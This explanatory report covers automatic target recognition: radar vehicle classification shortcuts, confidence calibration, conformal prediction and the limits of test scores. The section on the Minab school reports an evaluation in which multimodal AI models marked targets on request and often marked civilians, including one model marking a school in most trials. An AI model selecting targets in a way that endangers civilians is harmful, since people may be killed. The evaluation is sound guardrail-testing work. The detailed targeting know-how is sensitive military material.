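Engineers later used these figures as the detail needed for a 50% chance of success. The number of line pairs across a target is inversely proportional to its distance. Without haze, a camera that can just detect a tank at 6.4 kilometres can therefore recognise it as a tank at 1.6 kilometres and identify the model at 1 kilometre. Over most of the camera's range, its user can detect a vehicle but not identify it.

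The figures are averages over nine targets, and the values for identification ranged from about five to eight line pairs. They also do not account for what the target might be confused with. Telling a T-62 from a T-72 surely takes more detail than telling a T-62 from a jeep, but the criteria give one number for both. The criteria describe people looking at a display, so they do not predict how a network will perform. They also suit radar poorly, because radar shows a target as bright points that do not form an outline. They still show that a sensor good enough for detection can be far too coarse for identification.

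### Learning tanks from simulated radar

Real radar pictures of another country's vehicles from every direction are expensive or impossible to collect. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* describes an attempt to replace them with simulated ones. The researchers downloaded one 3D model for each of the ten MSTAR vehicle classes and computed radar pictures of it with two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. MOCEM finds plates and corners in the 3D model and calculates their echoes with formulas, while Salsa follows rays as they bounce off the vehicle. Each simulator produced a picture for every half degree of azimuth at three depression angles, or 2,160 pictures per vehicle.

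During training, the program randomly varied the sharpness, noise and background of these pictures and removed some of the brightest points, so that the network would not depend on details that the simulators get wrong. The researchers then tested the network on real MSTAR pictures. Accuracy was 80.6% after training on MOCEM's pictures, 86.4% with Salsa's and 87.9% with both. Accuracy therefore differed by almost six percentage points between the two simulators, even with the same 3D models and training method.

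With both simulators, accuracy varied widely between vehicles:

| Vehicle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| D7 bulldozer | 99% |
| ZIL-131 truck and ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | about 84% each |
| T-62 | 81.7% |
| T-72 | 76.1% |

The network labelled 20.4% of the T-72 pictures "T-62", and these mistakes make up 85% of its errors on the T-72. Counting both tanks as one class, "main battle tank", raises overall accuracy to 92.1%. Confusion between the two tanks therefore makes up about a third of all the errors in a ten-class task.

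The real T-72 pictures show three tanks with different equipment, while the network had learned from a single 3D model. This probably contributed to the errors, but it cannot fully explain them, because the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, also appears in three versions and its accuracy was close to or above 90%. A difference such as a missing side skirt may matter more when another class looks similar.

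Most of the confusion between the tanks is probably excess error. A network trained on real MSTAR pictures does far better, even when the pictures show little more than the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that such a network was right 98.5% of the time, making about 48 errors in 3,203 pictures of all ten vehicles. The network trained on simulations made about 119 errors just by mistaking T-72s for T-62s. The real pictures therefore contain differences between these particular tanks that the network did not learn from the simulations.

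Those differences may not hold for every T-62 and T-72, however. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the serial numbers of the MSTAR vehicles, and the same T-62, number A51, is the only one in both the training and the test pictures. A network could tell it from the T-72s by a dent or a badly fitted fuel drum.

### Ninety-nine per cent, and 73 without the vehicle

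In the standard MSTAR test, a network trains on pictures taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on pictures taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks score about 99%. Shaya asked how much of that score comes from the vehicle and how much from the ground around it.

Shaya started with ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained separate copies on different versions of the pictures. One copy was trained on whole pictures, another on pictures with a blank square covering the vehicle, and a third on pictures with everything blank outside a square around the vehicle. Shaya tested each copy on the version it was trained on and averaged each result over three runs.

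| What the network saw | MSTAR (10 classes) | ATRNet-STAR (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

When a blank square covered the vehicle in MSTAR radar images, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, the network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The network can therefore identify vehicles from the ground around them. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter, probably because each vehicle stayed in one place while the radar flew past.

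The vehicle and its immediate surroundings are enough for 98.5% accuracy, so the figures do not mean that three quarters of the 99.1% comes from the ground. Either cue gives a high score, so the score does not show which one a network uses. Shaya describes an earlier experiment that gives more direct evidence. Blanking the ground in the test pictures lowered a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and blanking the vehicle lowered it to 27%. That network had learned from whole pictures, so the unfamiliar blank areas may have caused part of both drops.

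ATRNet-STAR is a newer and much larger collection, with 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. Its creators contrasted it with MSTAR's single grass field, but it contains the shortcut too. Shaya also tested whether the position of the blank square revealed the class. A network given only that position scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3%.

### New scenes

The ground becomes a liability when it changes. In ATRNet-STAR's scene test, networks train on pictures from sandstone and bare soil and then face a factory, a town and woodland:

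| What the network saw | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing most of the background raised accuracy on new scenes by eight points, so the background had caused some of the network's errors. But accuracy still reached only 30.8%, so most of the drop in accuracy remains unexplained.

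The pictures meant to show only the vehicle still included some background. The square around the vehicle was 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle fitted into a box of 45 by 45, so more than two thirds of the picture was something else. The ground also changes the vehicle's own echoes in a way that cropping cannot remove, because pulses bounce between the hull and the surface beneath it.

The 96.8% may also be somewhat inflated. It comes from a tenth of the training collection that Shaya set aside. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so some of the set-aside pictures probably had near-copies in the training data. Correcting for this could narrow the gap between 96.8% and 22.8%, but would hardly close it.

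Shaya tested whether a network first trained on radar pictures relies more on the vehicle than one first trained on photographs. SARATR-X, which had trained on about 180,000 radar pictures, also scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, six points more than ConvNeXt, and on new scenes it scored 16.8%. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned to represent terrain well in its earlier training, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The ranking of the two networks on new scenes is uncertain, because the collection's creators found SARATR-X slightly ahead.

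### New angles

A change in depression angle is another distribution shift, which the user can measure because the aircraft's position is known. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and tested them on the angles left out. Shaya gave each network 230 training pictures per class, however many angles they came from.

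| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new pictures from that angle. With a gap of 15 degrees between training and test angles, training on one, two or three angles gave almost the same average score. Adding a more distant angle could even lower the score. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but only 63.9% when half of its training pictures came from 15 degrees instead. Extra angles might help if the total number of training pictures were larger.

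The averages hide large differences between equal gaps. Going from 30 to 45 degrees gave 71.0%, and going from 45 to 60 gave 41.6%. Shaya suggests that shadows, bright points and layover change fastest at steep angles. Layover is the shift of a vehicle's upper parts towards the radar, which happens because their echoes arrive early. Simple geometry supports only part of this suggestion. For a vehicle 2.5 metres high on flat ground:

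| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Layover shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

Shadows change most at shallow angles, so they are unlikely to explain the trouble at 60 degrees. Layover is a better candidate because it changes most at steep angles.

### Gaps in the library

Military systems compare new pictures with a reference library, and real libraries have gaps. A country may have pictures of its own vehicles from every angle but of a rival's new tank from only one. Shaya simulated these gaps by giving 30 of the 40 classes training pictures from two angles and the other ten from only one. Shaya then repeated the experiment with different groups of ten, so that every class was limited to one angle once.

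| Angle of the missing classes' training pictures → test angle | Missing classes, when no class has pictures at the test angle | Missing classes, when the other 30 do | The other 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

In both comparisons, the missing classes had the same number of training pictures, taken from the same angle. They did worse only because the library held better pictures of other vehicles.

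The training penalty explains why. No training picture taken at 60 degrees showed a missing class, so a network that learns to recognise the look of a 60-degree picture can lower its penalty by ruling those ten classes out. This works on the training pictures, where the probability of a missing class at 60 degrees is zero, but it fails when a vehicle from one of those classes appears at that angle. At the 45-degree gap, the network gave 89.5% of the missing classes' pictures the name of a library vehicle, and only about 1.5% the name of another missing one.

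A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem. If all classes are equally common, filling in three quarters of the library raises overall accuracy at 60 degrees from about 22% to 54%, even though accuracy on the missing quarter falls by more than half.

Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded the networks' answers without recording their confidence or whether the wrong names belonged to look-alikes. Some evidence on confidence comes from a US Air Force program that failed in 2021 when its viewing angle changed.

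Shaya proposes a remedy that does not require a better network. For each class that a picture might show, software can calculate the gap between the picture's angle and the nearest angle in the library, and pass the picture to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule would catch angles missing from the library, but not a new scene or an unfamiliar version of a vehicle.

### Reading a score near 99%

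An accuracy of 99.1% on the MSTAR test means about 29 errors in 3,203 images, so a method that scores 0.2 points higher corrects about six of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the test as close to saturation, and it can no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, for example, had the same score even though they relied on the background to different degrees.

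The score shows that a network can separate these particular vehicles, in that field, when the angle changes by two degrees. Recognizing other vehicles of the same types is harder. Fu and colleagues trained an ordinary network on one T-72, one BMP-2 and two other vehicles, then tested it on different T-72s and BMP-2s. It was right 58.2% of the time. They had deliberately given 30% of the training pictures wrong labels, which accounts for some of the errors. But with 40% wrong labels, the same kind of network still scored 77.9% on the standard ten-class test, so the unfamiliar versions probably caused many of the errors.

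Fu and colleagues compared random wrong labels with swaps between similar classes, such as the T-62 and the T-72. Their method for repairing labels reached 98.1% accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong at random, but only 90.7% when 40% were swapped between similar classes, which is the more likely mistake in practice.

Shaya recommends publishing three other numbers with any accuracy score: accuracy with the vehicle removed, accuracy with the background removed, and the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. The first two require only two extra training runs.

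### Classes that differ only in use

A T-62 and a T-72 are built differently, even when a picture hides the difference, but a school and a barracks can occupy identical buildings. One is a school because children are taught there, and a satellite picture shows at most some traces of that use. If those traces are faint or ambiguous, the Bayes error is high no matter how sharp the picture is, and only other information, such as a current map, can lower it.

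The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, is one such case. It stands beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and its building used to be part of that compound, according to Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school*.

The evaluation company Vals AI used the Minab site to test general-purpose AI models that accept images. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, reports that models asked to find people and targets usually complied and often marked civilians. The Minab test used real satellite images from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the compound. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers asked the models to mark military targets with points or boxes,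 and counted the school as marked if a box covered it or a point fell inside its outline.

Each model received the plain request 32 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 trials (69%), and OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. All the trials involved the same school, so they measure how consistently a model answers about it but provide little evidence about schools in general.

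The counts also depend on whether a model marks any targets at all, as well as on whether it recognizes the school. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, when asked plainly, mostly returned empty lists or refused. Such responses leave the school unmarked whether or not the model can tell a school from a barracks.

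A model's willingness to mark targets can also change greatly between versions. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 in 92%. Opus 4.5 rarely marked any target, so it could hardly have marked the school often, whether or not it recognised the school.

Separating the two would require each model's hit rate on the real military buildings next to the school. If Opus 5.5 marked those buildings 90% of the time, its d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. At 69%, its d′ would be zero. For a model that marks neither the buildings nor the school, d′ cannot be calculated.

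The Vals test also does not measure the programs that armed forces use. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) notes that the US Department of Defense has used machine vision to identify targets since 2021, and that large language models arrived later. Vals tested commercial models without the legal checks, human review and other intelligence that are part of a real decision. Anthropic said that the requests broke its rules and that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

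### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, months before the Vals test, a US strike hit the school. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

Published accounts attribute the Minab school strike mainly to outdated information. Amnesty International raised this possibility in March because the building had once belonged to the compound. In September, Chennamkulath (2026) wrote in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the basic problem was an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Bloomberg, quoted by IBTimes UK, cited "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI". Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helped to select targets, says there is no evidence that its software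 was at fault. The Pentagon was still investigating in November.

Claude was part of Maven at the time, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The 22 marks in the Vals test do not show that Claude or any other model contributed to the strike. The two cases also involve different errors. In the test, models had to judge a building's purpose from pictures that showed the dividing wall. With an outdated record, the label is wrong before anyone looks at a picture, so a classifier that trusted it would be wrong even if it could tell schools from barracks perfectly.

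Better information sharing could have prevented the error, as could a better classifier. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not exchange the information.

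## Whether confidence scores identify the hard cases

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, such as "T-72, 93%". If low scores reliably marked the hard cases, a user could act on the confident answers and check the rest. Usually, the network computes a raw score for each class, a formula called softmax converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100%, and the largest percentage serves as the confidence score. The formula does not guarantee that answers with 93% confidence are right 93% of the time.

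### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually measure miscalibration, the mismatch between a classifier's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a classifier gets 75 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 55 of 100 right at 60% confidence. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 10 points.

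Someone deciding which answers to check also needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

A classifier can have either property without the other. Imagine two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time:

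| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 99% | 98% | about 20 points | 1 |

Although C is perfectly calibrated, its scores can't be used to identify the fifth of its answers that are wrong. A threshold at 98.5% would catch all of D's errors, even though D is badly overconfident.

Some real models behave much like C. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-2B photographs of food with four possible answers and asked it to state its confidence. Its average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% under all 19 picture conditions. When Ferdous shrank the pictures heavily and enlarged them again, the model was right 92% of the time, which was close to its stated confidence, but that confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. The probabilities that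 the network computed for the words of its answers ranked the same cases far better, with an AUROC of 0.95. The model made only about eight errors in 100 pictures, so these figures are rough, and the wrong options were random dishes instead of look-alikes.

Developers can use labelled cases to correct miscalibrated scores after training, but this does little to improve the ranking of cases by confidence, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* If the correction preserves the order of the scores, the most confident half of the cases stays the same. The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number before softmax. With two classes it cannot change the order of the cases, and with more classes it rarely does. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs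 in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error but hardly improved the choice of which answers to accept. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice the most.

Calibration still matters to anyone who sets a fixed threshold. With D's scores, a rule to accept answers above 90% would accept everything.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

A case is ambiguous if its features fit two known classes, and unfamiliar if they fit none. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, treat these as separate reasons for a classifier to decline a case. Another measurement may settle an ambiguous case, while an unfamiliar one may need new training examples or a new class.

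A standard confidence score reflects how ambiguous a target is between the known classes, but not whether it belongs to either. In the drone example, where type A averages 6 metres, type B averages 7 and d′ is 2, a vehicle of 6.5 metres is ambiguous and gets a confidence of 50%. A vehicle of 12 metres is almost certainly neither type, because it is ten standard deviations longer than the average B. But it is even further from the average A, so softmax gives "B" with more than 99.9999% confidence. Softmax compares the classes only with each other, so confidence can be high even when the vehicle fits both badly.

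A low score is also ambiguous, because a bus that measures 6.5 metres gets the same 50% score as a real A or B of that length.

Software can also measure how far a case lies from the nearest class average. That check would reject the 12-metre vehicle but accept the 6.5-metre one, which is only one standard deviation from either average. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) likewise found that, in neural networks, softmax scores separated ambiguous pictures from ordinary ones well, while distance-based scores detected unfamiliar pictures but not ambiguous ones.

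How badly softmax confuses ambiguous pictures with unfamiliar ones probably depends on the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrated the problem with a training set that was half ordinary handwritten digits and half artificial pictures that lay between two digits. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) objects that so many ambiguous training pictures justifiably lower a network's confidence on familiar material, which makes low confidence a weaker sign of unfamiliarity. The objection is fair for digits, which people usually write clearly. But the same reasoning suggests the problem is worse for similar classes, because a collection full of head-on T-62s and T-72s really does contain many ambiguous pictures.

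Neither check catches an unknown vehicle that resembles a known one. If a third type also averages 7 metres, the software will label most of its members "B" as confidently as it labels real Bs. Networks can make this mistake even when the pictures look different, because they sometimes give unfamiliar inputs nearly the same internal features as familiar ones.

### What a 90% rule costs

In selective classification, a classifier can decline cases and pass them on, usually to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it keeps. The best possible case illustrates how similarity affects coverage. In that case, the drone software has the exact probabilities, the two types are equally common and no other vehicles appear, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The software answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, or odds of at least 9 to 1.

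The odds at t standard deviations from the midpoint are e^(d′t), so the software classifies a vehicle only if t is at least ln(9)/d′. At a d′ of 2, that is 1.1 standard deviations, or 55 centimetres, so the software declines to classify any vehicle between 5.95 and 7.05 metres, a range that includes the average vehicle of each type.

| d′ | Error with no rule | Coverage with the 90% rule | Error on the cases it keeps |
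|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 93% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 48% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 5% | 7.2% |

The error on accepted cases stays below 10% throughout because every accepted answer has at least a 90% chance of being right. But coverage falls sharply as the targets look more alike, even when the confidence scores are perfect. At a d′ of 1, the software classifies only 48 of 1,000 vehicles and leaves the other 952 to someone else. A stricter threshold reduces coverage further. At a d′ of 2, raising the threshold to 99% lowers the error to 0.5% and coverage to 10%.

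The software's best guess would have been correct for most of the declined cases (73% of them at a d′ of 2), but it cannot identify which ones.

Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all of its right answers before any wrong one. At a d′ of 2, the software's guesses are right 84% of the time, so the ideal classifier would accept 84% of the vehicles without error. Software that measures only length cannot come close to this, because two vehicles of the same length get the same score even if the answer is right for one and wrong for the other. In this example, the shortfall comes entirely from the overlap that sets the Bayes error. Rabanser and Papernot add that weak models, poor ranking, small test sets and distribution shift can widen the shortfall in practice.

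### Lists of possible classes

Instead of declining a doubtful case, a classifier can name several candidates. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that choose the list so that it includes the right class at a rate the user sets. Fargion, Dabah and Tirer (2026), in *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity*, describe three steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a class fits a picture, such as 1 minus its softmax share.
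2. Compute the score of the true class for a set of labelled pictures kept out of training, and find the cut-off that gives the required rate. With 99 pictures and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score.
3. For each new picture, list every class whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every class with a softmax share of at least 15%. A picture with shares of 60% for the T-72, 35% for the T-62 and 5% for the BMP-2 gets the list "T-72, T-62".

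If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the list includes the true class. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor or badly calibrated, though a poor network will produce long lists.

Similar classes also lengthen the lists. If the drone software has exact probabilities and a 99% target, it lists both types for 4% of vehicles at a d′ of 4, 62% at a d′ of 2 and 90% at a d′ of 1. Since there are only two types, listing both doesn't help the user identify the vehicle.

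The guarantee is also easy to misread because it covers the average over all cases, not each kind of case. At a d′ of 1, only about 10% of the vehicles get a single name, and this group contains every list that misses the true type. Those misses make up 1% of all cases, so about one single-name answer in ten is wrong despite the 99% guarantee. For this reason, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* against treating single-name lists as especially safe. They recommend selective classification to anyone who wants a guaranteed accuracy on the accepted cases.

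Average coverage, the share of a conformal predictor's lists that include the right class, can also hide failures on similar classes. Suppose a system handles ten equally common vehicles and includes the right name 96% of the time for eight distinctive ones, but only 66% of the time for two similar tanks. Its average is 90%, so it meets a 90% coverage requirement. For an army that faces mostly those two tanks, coverage would be well below 90%.

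In pictures of seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the lists met the overall target but included the right answer too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than required for ordinary moles. They attribute this to melanoma's rarity. Melanomas can also look like moles, which may contribute, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

In one of Fargion and colleagues' tests on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the target coverage was 95%, but the worst class fell 26.5 points short, at 68.5%. With about 40 test pictures per class, chance alone would put the worst class somewhere near 80%, so it does not fully explain the shortfall. The test did not establish whether the worst classes had close look-alikes.

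A separate cut-off for each class would extend the guarantee to every class, but it needs enough labelled examples of each. Under the rule in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), a class with fewer than 19 examples gets an infinite cut-off at a 95% target, so its name appears on every list. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) proposes a compromise that averages coverage across classes with equal weight, so that common classes don't dominate the average. This helps with rare classes but not with similar ones. The ten vehicles above, for example, were already equally common, so weighting them equally leaves their average coverage at 90%.

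No method can guarantee the stated coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, as Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. They found that the rate of misses varies with the classifier's confidence and with how much the classifier differs from the best possible one. They therefore designed their method to target the right coverage at each combination of the two, and it generally made coverage more even across classes.

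### Using similarity to shorten the lists

Fargion and colleagues add a penalty to the score of every class that is unlike the network's first choice. If the first choice is "otter", "seal" gets little or no penalty and "tulip" gets a full one. They recompute the cut-off with the penalties included, so the guarantee still holds. The new cut-off is slightly higher, which may let in another look-alike, but on average the method removes more names than it adds.

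One version uses groups that people have defined, such as the 20 groups of five classes in CIFAR-100. Another measures similarity from the average features that the network itself computes for each class. With a network that was right 78.9% of the time on CIFAR-100 and a target of 95%, the average length of the lists was:

| Scoring rule | Without the penalty | With human-made groups | With the network's own similarity |
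|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 5.79 | 4.52 | 3.79 |
| LAC | 3.82 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

LAC scores a label as 1 minus its softmax share, and RAPS is a more elaborate score. A user could get nearly the same result as the 35% reduction with RAPS by switching to LAC without any penalty, so the 23% reduction with LAC is probably the better measure of what similarity adds. On ImageNet, where the lists were already short, adding the penalty lowered the average only from 1.88 names to 1.80.

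The shorter lists did not fix the uneven coverage. Fargion and colleagues report no significant change overall in the shortfall for the worst class, and in the RAPS example the shortfall grew from 8.3 to 11.8 points. The targets that remain on a list also tend to look alike, which suits a user who would treat every tank on the list the same way but doesn't help one who has to tell the T-62 from the T-72.

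### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

Everything so far assumes that conditions stay the same. If type B vehicles become 25 centimetres shorter, as in the earlier example, the drone software's probabilities are out of date. At a d′ of 2 with the 90% rule, the error rate on accepted type B vehicles rises from 3.7% to 17%, even though the software still reports at least 90% confidence in every accepted answer.

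An experimental target recogniser failed much more badly in a US Air Force test. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the test in 2021. The program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was right perhaps 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

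If those figures are averages, the calibration error was at least 65 percentage points. A commander who accepted answers at that level of confidence would have been wrong about three-quarters of the time. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The case is a good warning about relying on confidence when conditions change, but weak evidence for anything more precise. It comes from a spoken account by an officer, who did not give the number of trials or explain whether the errors were missed missiles, false alarms or wrong labels. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the errors. Nothing in the account suggests that the program confused missiles with look-alikes.

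Conformal prediction would not have helped the program, because its guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with tissue samples from several hospitals. Lists of possible labels built with pictures from some hospitals did not contain the correct label at the intended rate at others. Changing only the mix of healthy and cancerous samples also broke the guarantee. New cut-offs based on 1,000 labelled pictures from the other hospitals restored the intended rate there, but an air force may not have 1,000 labelled pictures of an enemy's missiles from above.

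### Recent results on calibration

The largest recent comparison suggests that developers can reduce overconfidence without eliminating it when images differ from the training data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks for eight tasks in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* and tested them on real differences, such as a new hospital, scanner or location. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and combining three networks improved calibration further.

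For single networks, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data also helped under shift, but on several tasks it made calibration worse under familiar conditions. Temperature scaling, for example, applies the same correction to every picture, so a correction strong enough for a new hospital will probably make the network's confidence scores too low in the old one.

Recalibration can also fail on military targets without any dramatic change. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that two standard methods, isotonic regression and a form of binning, barely improved confidence scores on MSTAR radar images or made them worse.

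Fine-grained classes do not necessarily make a model overconfident. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for a vision-language model with no extra training for the task:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 97.1% | 3.4 points |
| Cars | 75.0% | 3.3 points |
| Aircraft | 35.9% | 6.6 points |

The model was wrong about nearly two thirds of the aircraft, but its average confidence was within 6.6 points of its accuracy, so it was at most about 43%. A user could tell from these scores that the task is hard, but would have few answers to act on, because at most about 47% could have had a confidence of 90% or more, and probably far fewer did.

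Attempts to raise accuracy can make confidence scores less reliable. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text that a model compares with each image so that its answer becomes more decisive. *D-TPT* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy but worsened calibration across eleven fine-grained datasets. The paper's own method reduced the calibration error on average, but the paper presents Stanford Cars as a case where the method failed.

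Papers on newer training methods report low calibration errors even on altered pictures. *M-PFT* (2026) lowered the average error on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artworks, from 3.9 points to 2.0. These averages over whole collections do not measure how well the confidence scores rank individual answers.

A low calibration error also does not show how a model arrives at its stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that can write out its reasoning before answering. Special training lowered the calibration error but did not tie the stated confidence more closely to the quality of that reasoning. The link was weakest for errors in perceiving the image, which matter most when targets look alike.

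Neither kind of confidence was reliable on Ferdous's darkest pictures. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the average stated confidence stayed at 87%. The network's own probabilities, which had ranked errors well in blurred and compressed pictures, fell by only about six points, and their AUROC dropped to 0.62. Temperature scaling fitted on clear pictures raised the calibration error on the dark ones from 65 to 76 points. Ferdous therefore recommends checking a picture's quality before the model classifies it, because a confidence threshold applied afterwards would miss most of these errors.

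## Predicting reliability from tests

A classifier gives confidence scores only once it is in use, but people have to decide whether to use it before then, usually based on a test. Suppose a classifier names 95 of 100 test vehicles correctly, and an army concludes that it will be right about 95% of the time in the field.

### From the test to the field

Psychologists make a similar leap when they infer general ability from an intelligence test. They have developed validity theory, which requires testers to state the conditions that would justify such an inference, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning. The army's conclusion needs at least five premises:

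1. The vehicles in the field belong to the classes in the test.
2. Hard cases are as common in the field as in the test.
3. The sensor, viewing angles, weather and enemy behaviour are the same.
4. The test had enough independent trials.
5. The score measures what the user will act on.

New classes are the most obvious reason a classifier does worse in use than in tests. A classifier that has to choose among ten vehicle types gets every vehicle of an eleventh type wrong. If one vehicle in ten is of an unknown type, a classifier that is 95% accurate on the rest is 85.5% accurate overall.

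The mix of cases matters even when every class is familiar, as the calculations with easy and hard cases showed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The true mix is often hard to determine because records of use can be incomplete and important kinds of case may be rare.

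Accuracy can fall even when the change in conditions is harder to see than the 15-degree change in radar angle that cut it to 57%. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tested networks on newly collected pictures meant to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set. The error rates of fourteen networks rose by a factor of 2.4 to 3.1. The best network's error rate rose from 2.9% to 7.0%, and the margin of error on the new figure (6.0% to 8.2%) is too high for chance to explain the increase. The five networks with the fewest errors on the old pictures also had the fewest on the new ones, so the old test was useful for choosing a network even though it greatly underestimated how often that network would be wrong.

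A test can also measure the wrong thing, as overall accuracy did for the two cockpit alarms that missed different numbers of conflicts. In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) propose a general check, which is that a score is enough to make a decision only if every situation consistent with the score would lead to the same decision. In one of their controlled experiments, prediction ranges contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for a different quantity that mattered in use.

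### How many trials are enough?

If a classifier's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no errors in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any number of faultless trials,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

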